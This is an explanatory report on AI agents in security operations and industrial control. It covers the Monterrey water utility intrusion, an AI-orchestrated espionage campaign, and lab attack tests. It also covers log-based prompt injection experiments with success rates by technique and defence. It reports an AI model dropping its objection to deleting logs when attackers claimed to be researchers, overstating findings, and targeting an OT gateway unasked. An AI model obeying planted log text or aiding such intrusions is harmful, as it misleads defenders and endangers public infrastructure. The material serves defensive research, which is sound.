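# Multi-agent AI systems in critical infrastructure and cyber defence: the threat landscape

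## AI agents in security operations and industrial control

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and takes actions through software tools, with little or no human involvement. These tools might search log files, manage support tickets or disable a user account. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass messages, tasks or results to one another. Since about 2025, companies have sold such systems for cyber defence, where they read security alerts and decide which ones deserve attention. Researchers have also built prototypes that help run power grids and plants. Attackers can steer an agent's actions by planting text where the agent will read it. In a multi-agent system, agents can also rely on one another's mistakes, so errors can spread whether or not an attacker caused them.

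An agent works in a loop. A program sends the language model a text containing standing instructions, the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool and appends the result, and the model reads the longer text and picks the next step. In a larger system, an orchestrator agent divides the task among subordinate agents, each with its own instructions and tools, and collects their results. Some agents also create sub-agents by themselves, as ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, points out in guidance it wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. The organisation that owns such a system may therefore not know in advance exactly which agents will run.

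Most of these agents work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's networks and respond to attacks. A SOC relies on logs, the records that computers keep of logins, running programs and network connections. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers the logs, compares them with detection rules and produces an alert when it finds a match. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but somebody still has to check them and either close each one or escalate it to a more senior analyst. SOCs call this first check tier-1 triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the choice is lopsided, because a closed alert may never get a second look.

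The main reason to hand alert investigation to AI agents is that security teams can't keep up with the volume of alerts. Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026) reports a survey for the vendor Prophet Security in which respondents said that 28% of their alerts go uninvestigated, and about 60% said that an alert they had missed or skipped later proved to matter.

### One alert, four agents

In a hypothetical attack on a water utility, someone tries a few common passwords against every staff account at two in the morning and gets into a maintenance engineer's account. A detection rule fires, and four agents handle the alert in turn.

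The triage agent reads the alert record, which contains the detection rule, the time, the account, the login's source address, and any text the login attempt left in the log. It treats the rule's description as true. It may change only the alert's status, either closing the alert or passing it on. Here it passes the alert on with a short summary.

The investigation agent reads that summary, pulls the engineer's earlier logins, and checks the unfamiliar address with an outside threat-intelligence service. It relies on the triage agent to define the question, and on the logs and the outside service for the facts. It is allowed to read widely but can write only to the case file. It notes there that the account has opened a session on a computer where engineers keep the plant's control programs.

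The decision agent reads the case file but rarely the raw logs, so it relies on the investigation agent to have searched widely enough and reported faithfully. It can set the verdict and order a response, and here it orders the account disabled and the computer disconnected from the network.

The response agent receives the decision agent's order and relies on it completely, because it has no evidence of its own. It also has the strongest permissions of the four agents and can lock accounts, isolate computers and block addresses. A careful designer adds an approval gate at this step, where a human or a program must approve an action before the agent carries it out.

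Agents later in this chain can take more powerful actions but see less of the original evidence. The triage agent, which reads text that outsiders can write, can only close or forward an alert. The response agent can disconnect a computer but reads only what another agent has written. An attacker who wants the system to do damage therefore needs several agents to pass on a false claim. Staying undetected requires only that one agent close one alert.

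Commercial systems have more components but a similar structure. The security firm Critical Start sells a system with ten specialised agents, according to Help Net Security's *Critical Start expands MDR capabilities with multi-agent AI system* (2026). Its investigation agent recommends a verdict to a human analyst, and its response agent needs human authorisation for sensitive actions.

### Why text can steer an agent

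In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an AI agent will read, to make the agent treat it as an instruction. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden target is the agent that monitors the mailbox. The water utility's agents also read a lot of text written by outsiders, including email subjects, file names, web pages and the contents of failed login attempts.

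The weakness comes from how language models produce text. A model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In the notation that Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, use, the probability of a whole sequence $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is

$$p(w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{<t}),$$

where $w_{<t}$ stands for everything before position $t$. The owner's instructions, the analyst's question and the log line an attacker typed all sit together in $w_{<t}$, and all of them influence the next token. Developers can put markers around the untrusted part and train the model to ignore commands inside it. That helps, but the markers are tokens as well, and obeying them is a learned tendency that holds more often or less often. Databases had a similar problem, and programmers largely solved it by sending the command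 and the data separately, so that the database never runs the contents of a name field. A language model has no separate channel of that kind. Training can make injection rarer, but it can't supply a guarantee.

Rojas and colleagues similarly conclude that a model has no built-in way to distinguish a number that a trusted solver computed from one it made up, and that it writes both equally fluently.

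The harm an injection can do depends on the agent's access rights. If an attacker with few rights tricks a trusted program into using its greater rights on the attacker's behalf, security engineers call the program a confused deputy. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to rewrite contracts and approve payments. The fraud looks legitimate because the audit logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent. In the four-agent pipeline, the response agent is the obvious candidate for this kind of attack. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. This limits the damage even when the trick works.

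### From office networks to machinery

Everything so far concerns information technology (IT), an organisation's business computers and networks. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, breakers and turbines. At the lowest level of a typical plant's control system, a rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) directly controls a machine. For example, it might read a tank's water level and start or stop a pump. At the level above, operators monitor and control the whole plant or network through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software.

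Engineers commonly organise these systems using the Purdue model, which has levels from 0 (the machinery) to 5 (the corporate network). In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber agencies, and partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) that uses the model to show where different kinds of AI belong.

| Level | What sits there | AI uses in the guidance |
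|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Mainly a source of data for predictive models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small predictive models in some controllers, for instance to spot anomalies |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Predictive models that warn of early equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as databases of past measurements | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
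| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; threat detection across IT and OT data |

Language models are used mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The lower levels use predictive models, which produce forecasts or warnings from measurements. Nobody can redirect these models with written instructions, though false sensor readings can still mislead them.

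An agent's mistakes are more serious in systems closer to the physical equipment. If the response agent isolates an office laptop by mistake, an employee loses a morning's work, but if it isolates a SCADA server, operators may be unable to monitor pumps that are still running. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that operational technology (OT) can harm people and property, and their examples include dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic. Many IT mistakes can also be reversed, for example by restoring a file or re-enabling an account, while the flooding of a street cannot. The agencies therefore advise against letting language models make safety decisions in OT.

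The levels are connected, though, and criminals and state hackers have repeatedly moved from business networks into OT, where recovery can take days or weeks (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). So an agent that sorts alerts on the business side also matters to the plant, because it may be what catches or misses an intruder heading there. Few SOCs would see that intruder arrive. In Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a training organisation, only 16% said their SOC covers all its at-risk industrial and other connected devices, and another 29% said it covers some.

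### How far deployment has gone

The large vendors now sell SOC agents, mainly for the early steps of the pipeline. Microsoft's are typical. Its Security Alert Triage Agent decides whether phishing, identity and cloud alerts are real threats and explains its verdict in plain language, according to the company blog post *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026). Its Security Analyst Agent searches up to about 100 megabytes of security data and returns findings with supporting evidence. Vendors have announced more than customers can use. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* describes one cloud vendor that announced nine kinds of agent in April 2025. In August 2026, that vendor's trial offered only one agent, for triage and investigation, limited to ten runs an hour. Vectra AI competes in this market, and a trial may not include a vendor's whole range.

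How many teams use agents depends heavily on who asks, and how.

- Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools of some kind, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. SANS (2026) thanks sponsors for supporting the survey, and the question covers much more than agents.
- DeMattia and Gruber (2026), in *The Agentic SOC*, surveyed 300 North American practitioners at Google's expense. They found 31% with agentic AI in production and 23% with firm plans for it. The most common worry, at 40%, was whether the agents' decisions and actions are reliable.
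- The vendor Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders for its report on the second half of 2026, and 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports.

Strike48 presents its 74% as a jump from 36% in May. The May figure comes from Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), which had only 100 respondents, so some of the jump may come from the change of sample. According to Vectra AI, the analyst firm Gartner put market penetration at 1% to 5% in June 2026. Market penetration is a different measure from whether respondents have deployed any agents, but such a wide gap suggests that many deployments are small.

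Whether agents may act without review matters more for the threat landscape. Here too, the figures come from companies that sell AI for security. Darktrace reports that 14% of security professionals let AI take remediation actions independently, while 70% require human approval. In Strike48's larger survey, 30% allow high or full autonomy, 23% let agents act within set boundaries, and 47% have humans carry out or pre-approve the actions. A survey for Prophet Security covered 250 people. Vectra AI reports that, among the surveyed teams already running AI in the SOC, 44% let it only recommend actions, 13% restrict it to read-only triage, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions alone, and 13% also let it carry out medium-risk ones. Those answers add up to 100%, so about 43% of these teams let AI take some actions alone.

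The results range from 14% to just over half, depending on whether small, bounded actions count. Probably a sizeable minority of teams let agents take minor actions alone, and a human must still approve most of the serious ones.

Closing an alert is also an action, but surveys of "remediation" don't cover it. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* reports that 57% of the teams using AI require a human to review every verdict before closure. An intruder trying to avoid detection would target the remaining teams, which have no such requirement.

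### What the benchmarks measure

Tsegai and colleagues built the closest test of triage itself. They replayed four days of recorded company logs, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM and gave agents 1,247 alerts one at a time, 225 of them from the attack. The agents decided what to search for and when to stop. Each of the five common single-agent designs tested missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, a single pass with at most three tool calls, performed best.

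Many of the errors came from searches that found nothing. When none of an agent's searches returned a record, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents tended to treat an empty result as evidence that an alert was harmless, but it shows only that one search found nothing, and intruders can delete logs. Telling an agent to check its own work made the results worse. In one design, the review step corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

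The team then split the work among four agents. A Strategist plans the searches and commits to a written verdict, and an Executor runs the searches. An Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for flaws. A Judge decides or asks for another round, and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate one. With the same underlying model, this system missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to humans.

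That is a large improvement, and the arrangement of roles seems to have mattered more than raw model ability. A small open-weight model did about as well in the same four roles as the main model, GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025 and has long been superseded. But the evidence is narrow. All but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, and nobody in the recorded attack was trying to fool an AI agent.

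The same data help with a figure that vendors like to quote. The security company Stellar Cyber reports that humans agreed with its triage software 99.7% of the time in customer trials, where the software closed 8,047 alerts by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026). On Tsegai and colleagues' alerts, a program that dismissed everything would be right 82% of the time and catch no attacks at all. In a real queue, where attacks are much rarer, it would come closer to 100%. The share of attacks missed is the number to ask for. (Stellar Cyber keeps a human review step anyway.)

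*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested newer models on a public investigation exercise from the software company Splunk, with 31 scored questions about a website defacement and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%. The exercise dates from 2017, and some models could answer part of it without any tools, presumably from memory. For 23 of the questions, the agents also received context from earlier questions.

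Agents score lower when they have to find signs of an attack themselves. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten hacked cloud computers. The models received the computers' disks and a security product's alerts, and had to explain the intrusion and write a repair plan. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model achieved complete detection and repair on any machine. Agents found what the alerts pointed to, but often missed subtler traces and stopped after the first obvious fix. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested open-ended threat hunting, in which agents get no leads, and no model passed. According to Vectra AI's summary, the best model correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious activity. The benchmark dates from April and comes from Simbian, which sells SOC agents.

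These tests use different models and scoring, and later models would likely do better on all of them. Still, the results fit what Tsegai and colleagues saw. Agents are good at following up evidence they are given but much weaker at noticing that evidence is missing.

### What utilities run

Utilities are well behind SOCs in adopting AI agents. Rojas and colleagues judge that language-model agents have "barely reached" engineering work that needs verified, physically grounded calculation. The systems they review are research prototypes. For example, GridMind connects a language model to a power-flow solver, and Grid-Agent pairs a planning agent with a second agent that tests the plan in a sandbox. Plants already use AI, but largely the predictive kind in the lower rows of the Purdue table, for spotting anomalies and scheduling maintenance.

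Utilities' own accounts of using language-model agents in live control rooms are hard to find. This may partly reflect secrecy, since utilities have good reason not to disclose how they run their plants. Public evidence suggests that a utility's exposure to AI agents in 2026 comes mainly through its office network and security operations centre, and through whatever access those have to the plant's control systems.

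## The Monterrey water utility intrusion and the use of AI by attackers

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the business network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's AI model Claude to do most of the technical work. While exploring the network, Claude found a server that linked the offices to the plant's operational technology (OT), identified its purpose and tried a long list of passwords on it. None worked, and there is no sign that the attacker got any closer to the plant's controls.

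### How the intrusion unfolded

Most of the public evidence comes from two security companies. Gambit Security recovered a large amount of material from the attack in late February 2026 and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine the part about the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files from the intrusions, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

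The utility was one victim of a larger campaign against the Mexican state, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Some news reports give the same dates for the utility intrusion. Gambit counted nine breached government agencies, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* puts the number at 11 organisations plus the utility. SC Media noted that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Nobody has identified the attacker, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks.

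The attacker split the work between two companies' models. Claude took the attacker's instructions, planned the intrusion, and wrote and ran the tools. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data into structured reports in Spanish. OpenAI confirmed to Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1, and said it had banned the accounts and that summarising data on this scale also has legitimate security uses (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). Dragos describes the two models as a coordinated capability, though a human still set Claude's tasks.

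The attackers presented the wider campaign as a hunt for software bugs. SC Media reports that Claude objected when they asked it to delete logs and command histories. They got past the objection by posing as authorised security researchers.

Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques for exploring a network, collecting passwords and moving between machines. When part of it failed, Claude rewrote that part. A separate program for controlling the hacked computers went from basic to professional within two days. Dragos estimates that this way of working cut development time from days or weeks to hours.

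At the utility, the attacker told Claude to gather intelligence across the internal network. Claude catalogued the machines it could reach and found the server, which ran an industrial gateway. The gateway passes data between the plant's systems and the business network, and staff can use it to monitor and control equipment through an internal web page. Nobody had told Claude anything about industrial systems, and the attacker had shown no earlier interest in them, but Claude ranked the gateway as a valuable target because it probably offered a route towards the plant's systems. According to Dragos, Claude did this within hours of the first access to the business network.

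Claude then found that a single password protected the web page. It read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists combining default passwords with guesses specific to the utility, and ran an automated attempt to log in.

It is less clear how much of this Claude did on its own initiative. Dragos stresses that Claude identified the gateway and looked for ways in without being asked. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, which summarises a quarterly review by the security company Kaspersky, reports that the attacker was looking for data to steal, learned from Claude that the network contained a way towards OT, and then instructed Claude to attack it. The two accounts are compatible if Claude suggested the attack and the attacker then ordered it.

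Because the passwords held, the case says nothing about what Claude could have done with the plant's controls. It never saw them.

### An espionage campaign with an orchestrator

The Monterrey attacker instructed Claude directly. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group had already built something closer to a multi-agent system. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

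A human operator first entered a target. The group's software used Claude as an orchestrator, which broke the attack into small technical jobs and assigned them to Claude sub-agents. One sub-agent might scan for weaknesses while another tested whether a stolen password worked. The software tracked progress, collected the results and chose the next jobs, sometimes over several days.

This division of labour also helped the group get around Claude's safety training. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and no sub-agent had enough context to identify the wider campaign. The operators also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. So they had to deceive their own agents, much as an outsider would have to deceive the agents in a security operations centre (SOC).

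The group had its own approval gates, where humans had to agree before the software moved from exploring a target to breaking in, used stolen passwords to reach further systems, or settled which data to take. A shorter post by Anthropic puts the number at perhaps four to six decisions per target. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human review took only two to ten minutes. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the review took five to twenty minutes.

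Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. Outsiders can't check this estimate. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. That is still faster than people can type, and it fits the claim that humans were supervising rather than operating.

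Claude often overstated what it had found, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or secrets that turned out to be public. Anthropic regarded this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that the obstacle is shrinking fast. They point to the software project Curl. In 2025, programmes that pay for bug reports received large numbers of AI-written reports about bugs that didn't exist. In 2026, Curl was still getting many AI-written reports, but more of the reports it received described real vulnerabilities than before AI arrived.

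The campaign was about stealing information. Although its targets included chemical manufacturers, Anthropic describes no attempt to interfere with a plant.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

Attackers have also used AI to write tools aimed at industrial equipment. On 19 August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were targeting a widely used family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The agencies say the attackers look for controllers that are reachable from the internet and have old software or weak passwords, then connect using AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and its control program.

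AI seems to have played a more limited role here than in the other two cases. The agencies describe people using AI to write and improve scripts from public information about the controllers. They don't describe an agent choosing targets or running the operation, and they don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts.

The agencies think the attackers are probably exploring facilities and refining their methods so that they can cause disruption later. The agencies report read and write operations on the controllers' data, but no damage. Siemens told TechCentral.ie that the advisory contains no new vulnerabilities and that it had not identified an increase in attacks. This doesn't contradict the agencies, since the scripts rely on known flaws and poor configuration. It suggests that AI has so far made existing weaknesses easier to exploit rather than created new ones.

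### Physical damage that nobody has tied to AI

Attackers disrupted real plants in 2026. Over roughly six months, they hit water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and took a British gas-turbine power plant offline for four days. The timing of these attacks isn't enough to credit them to AI, and Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* points out that nobody has publicly attributed any of them to it.

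News reports differ on how closely AI was connected to the attacks on US water systems. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions an attack on those systems that used an apparently AI-generated script. Two days earlier, Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) had reported only that the scripts in the August advisory target a type of controller that also played a key role in the water attacks. The advisory doesn't say that the scripts caused the disruptions. Officials suspect Iranian state-backed hackers in the water attacks, and the same attackers may be behind the scripts, but a shared type of controller isn't evidence that AI was used in the water attacks.

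These attackers may not have needed AI. The US cyber agency CISA and its partners have been tracking a group, probably linked to Iran, that has targeted American controllers since at least March 2026. Help Net Security reports that this group uses the manufacturers' own software to connect to exposed controllers. It has copied control programs and changed the figures on operators' screens.

The disruption was also fairly limited. Some towns had abnormal water pressure and told residents to boil their water as a precaution, and the British plant's shutdown had no effect on the national power supply. Attacks with physical consequences are still rare. The security vendor Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

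### What models can do in a laboratory

In the Monterrey case, Claude stopped at a login page. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested what happens when a model gets past that point. At its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, it built a mock manufacturing plant with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The devices sat in layered network zones, as in a working factory. The testers told the models nothing about the plant except which network ranges they could work in.

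The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen set. They mapped the network, matched equipment with known weaknesses, wrote working attack code and got into the production systems. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. The test rules required human approval before any physical action. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

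One model detected that a protective relay, a device that trips breakers when it senses an electrical fault, was repeatedly trying to contact a partner that never responded. The model classified the relay as critical to safety and worked out how it might impersonate the missing partner. Another model tried to change what the operators' screens displayed, but first edited the wrong copy of the interface. When nothing changed, it investigated, found the right files and took over the display. It also found that one gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every controller it had discovered. Anyone who controlled the gateway could therefore send commands to those controllers while showing the operators false readings.

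Firewalls and other security tools slowed the models or flagged their activity, one controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. The models often found a way around these obstacles. But they relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' normal communication methods, so the results depend heavily on how well Booz Allen had secured its own plant. At Monterrey, a decent password was enough of a defence. The 16-minute figure comes from one run, not an average. Booz Allen also sells defences against AI attackers, so it benefits if customers find the result alarming.

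The security company Frenos tested only how well AI models plan attacks. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, it ran 16,980 tests on ten models: 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. The researchers gave each model a target, a starting point inside the network, a set of possible actions and a goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a workable sequence, and the researchers used a simulator to check whether the plan would reach the goal.

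Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives the scores, but Frenos did not name the models. Open-weight models are models whose files anyone can download and run.

| Models tested | Share of planning attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Other three frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best non-US open-weight model | 36.2% |
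| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The widely reported figure of 90% therefore applies to three models out of ten. A low score could mean that a model planned badly or that it refused to help, so the table doesn't rank the models by ability alone. Frenos also supplied much of what a real attacker would have to discover, so the models never had to find a target, break in or work out which actions were available. Even so, they sometimes skipped necessary steps or assumed access rights they didn't have.

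The gap between frontier and open-weight models matters because no company can cut off an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Anthropic and OpenAI could ban the accounts in the Mexican and Chinese cases because the attackers were using the companies' own services. The gap may not last. Booz Allen (2026) earlier tested 18 American and Chinese models and concluded that models elsewhere in the world were quickly catching up with the frontier.

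Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no product to sell, support the same conclusion. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computation a model could spend on the task brought a similar gain in performance, and the researchers saw no plateau. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by April 2026 two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete the whole corporate attack without help. AISI cautioned that the simulated network was small and weakly defended.

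### Is engineering knowledge still a barrier?

Dragos concluded from the Monterrey intrusion that current models don't give attackers any new capability specific to industrial systems. It also said its investigations had not found adversaries using autonomous AI to compromise or disrupt infrastructure. OpenAI's evaluation agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without an outside attacker, but that was an IT target. According to Kaspersky's review, one reason attacks on plants so rarely do serious damage is that many attackers can send a command to a controller, but few know which command would break the machine.

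Two attacks on Israeli targets illustrate this. At a food producer, an intruder changed valve settings in the refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The intruder had to understand refrigeration but did not need advanced hacking skills. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, could spread by USB stick, but the part meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure only added some text to a file. A programming error made the malware delete itself before it reached that step.

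Whether AI removes this barrier depends on which knowledge the attacker lacks. An attacker first has to recognise that a machine on the network matters to the plant, which Claude did in a real intrusion. The attacker then has to reach the controllers and get them to carry out commands, which Booz Allen's models did in a laboratory. Finally, the attacker has to know what change would cause serious harm to a particular process. There is least evidence that AI can supply this last kind of knowledge. Moving a robotic arm doesn't require knowing which movement would wreck a production line, and Frenos gave its models the goal and the possible actions.

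Dragos and the laboratories disagree less than their headlines suggest. Booz Allen's models also used familiar methods, and both companies say that AI mainly reduces the time and expertise an attack requires. The lack of new techniques is only weak reassurance, because attackers don't need them if the old ones work. The Monterrey attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of OT and still found a possible way towards it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, written for American water utilities, also concludes that AI-enabled attacks are not yet highly sophisticated but that more people can now attempt them.

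Dragos's assessment is also becoming outdated, because it describes what models did in January 2026 and they have improved since then. The company has since shifted its emphasis, and its *Frontier AI in OT Defense* describes adversaries as now using AI to speed up OT attacks. The need for process knowledge probably still protects many plants, particularly those with unusual equipment. Relying on that for long would be risky, because textbooks cover much of refrigeration and water treatment, and models are trained on many textbooks.

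### Less time to respond

A shorter attack leaves defenders less time to notice it. At Monterrey, Claude found the gateway in hours, and Dragos would expect a human to take considerably longer. In Booz Allen's fastest run, getting from the perimeter to the control zone took minutes. Researchers see the same acceleration when they use AI for defence. PNNL (2026), an American government laboratory, used an AI system to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant in three hours, a task that would normally take weeks.

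Mittelsteadt and colleagues use this to argue for automating defence. Human attackers can manage only a few intrusions at a time, whereas agents could pursue thousands of targets at once and adapt to each. Security operations centres would get more alerts and have less time for each one. The authors think defences that depend on human analysis may soon stop working, and recommend that AI companies and defenders develop AI systems to analyse and sort alerts. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly calls for AI-enabled defences that monitor constantly and fix problems before an adversary can exploit them.

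Companies that sell AI also argue that defenders should use it. Anthropic advises security teams to try AI for incident response and for automating work in security operations centres. Booz Allen reports that, in tests of its own product, defenders began containing an AI attacker within seconds after it touched a decoy system. In August 2026 an open letter called on AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, along with money and training. Axios noted that the signatories made no specific commitments.

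Much of the protection in these cases didn't depend on reacting quickly, which is a good objection to the argument from speed. The utility's password stopped Claude, and most of the August scripts can't reach an S7 controller that isn't accessible from the internet. Benny Czarny, the head of the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the answer is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. Dragos agrees that such basics remain necessary but expects them to stop fewer attacks as models improve, so it also wants utilities to monitor their OT networks.

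Human approval may also take less time than the argument assumes. The Chinese group kept people in charge of its important decisions, and their reviews took minutes while the agents worked for hours. A defender could do the same if someone who understands the case is awake, but many utilities have nobody watching overnight. With only 16 minutes available, a ten-minute review would also use up most of the time.

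Defenders have the strongest case for acting quickly on the business network, where staff can easily undo a mistaken lockout and a delay may let an intruder reach the plant. The case is much weaker inside OT, where mistakes are harder to reverse.

Nearly half the teams in Strike48's survey still require a human to carry out every action or approve it in advance. Faster attacks give them a reason to relax that rule, at least for minor containment. Their agents would then act on evidence that no human had checked. Some of that evidence, such as the text of a failed login, comes from the attacker.

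## Log entries written to mislead an AI security analyst

Attackers can write to many log fields besides the username in a failed login. For example, a web server records the URL a visitor requests and the user agent, a line of text that identifies the visitor's browser. The visitor's software supplies that line, so an attacker can put any text in it.

Indirect prompt injections are easier to deliver through logs than through most other channels. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page has to wait for an agent to visit the page, but a server logs every request it receives. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a single request can carry both an attack and an instruction to overlook it.

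A log that omits hostile text is poorer evidence, so defenders can't solve this problem by recording less. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes the same problem in cloud storage, where visitors choose file names and search terms and the provider rightly records them word for word. Decoys, fake resources that defenders set up to attract intruders, increase the risk because an intruder can write text to them and expect a defender to read it.

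Text planted in a log can sit in storage until an analyst asks a model about it, which is why Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, call the technique passive prompt injection. The planted text can also be long. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, reports that the AI assistant OpenClaw copied parts of incoming web requests straight into its logs, with room for nearly 15 kilobytes of an outsider's text, or a couple of thousand words.

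### The Watchtower experiment

The attacker in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment can send traffic to an organisation's public services but has no password, no access to the internal network and no way to edit logs afterwards. The attacker knows that a language model will read the logs, but not what instructions it has. The model only gives an assessment and can't run anything, so the attacker's goal is to make that assessment wrong.

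For each test, the researchers generated 200 artificial log entries. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, such as password guessing or attempts to slip commands into a database, and 80 were harmless. They then added one of four kinds of text to a field of each malicious entry that an attacker could control:

- a blunt command to disregard earlier instructions and call the entry harmless
- a false claim of authority, posing as a note from security staff who have already approved the entry
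- forged structure, which imitates the marker at the end of a log entry and follows it with an invented verdict
- a command dressed up to look like encoded data

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, either labelled the entries, summarised them or recommended a response. In the labelling task, an attack succeeded when the model called a malicious entry benign. In the response task, it succeeded when the model recommended doing nothing or discouraged escalation. A summary counted as corrupted if it followed instructions in the planted text, left out the attack or concluded that the activity was harmless when the entry showed otherwise.

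Pandey and Bhujang ran every combination with no defence and with each of three defences. Structured prompting puts each field inside labelled tags and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. The keyword filter adds a program that removes suspicious phrases before the model reads them. Constrained output instead adds a rule that the answer must be one of a few fixed labels or prewritten sentences. The researchers did not test the filter and constrained output together.

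The table gives the success rates for the two kinds of text that worked.

| Defence | Labels: false authority | Labels: forged structure | Summaries: false authority | Summaries: forged structure | Responses: false authority | Responses: forged structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Structured prompting | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
| Keyword filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
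| Constrained output | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

Without a defence, false claims of authority hid 68% of the malicious entries from the classifier, or about 82 of the 120. Blunt commands hid none, with or without a defence, and succeeded at most 15% of the time in the other two tasks. The fake encoded text never worked. These zero results also serve as a control, showing that the model could recognise the attacks when the added text wasn't persuasive.

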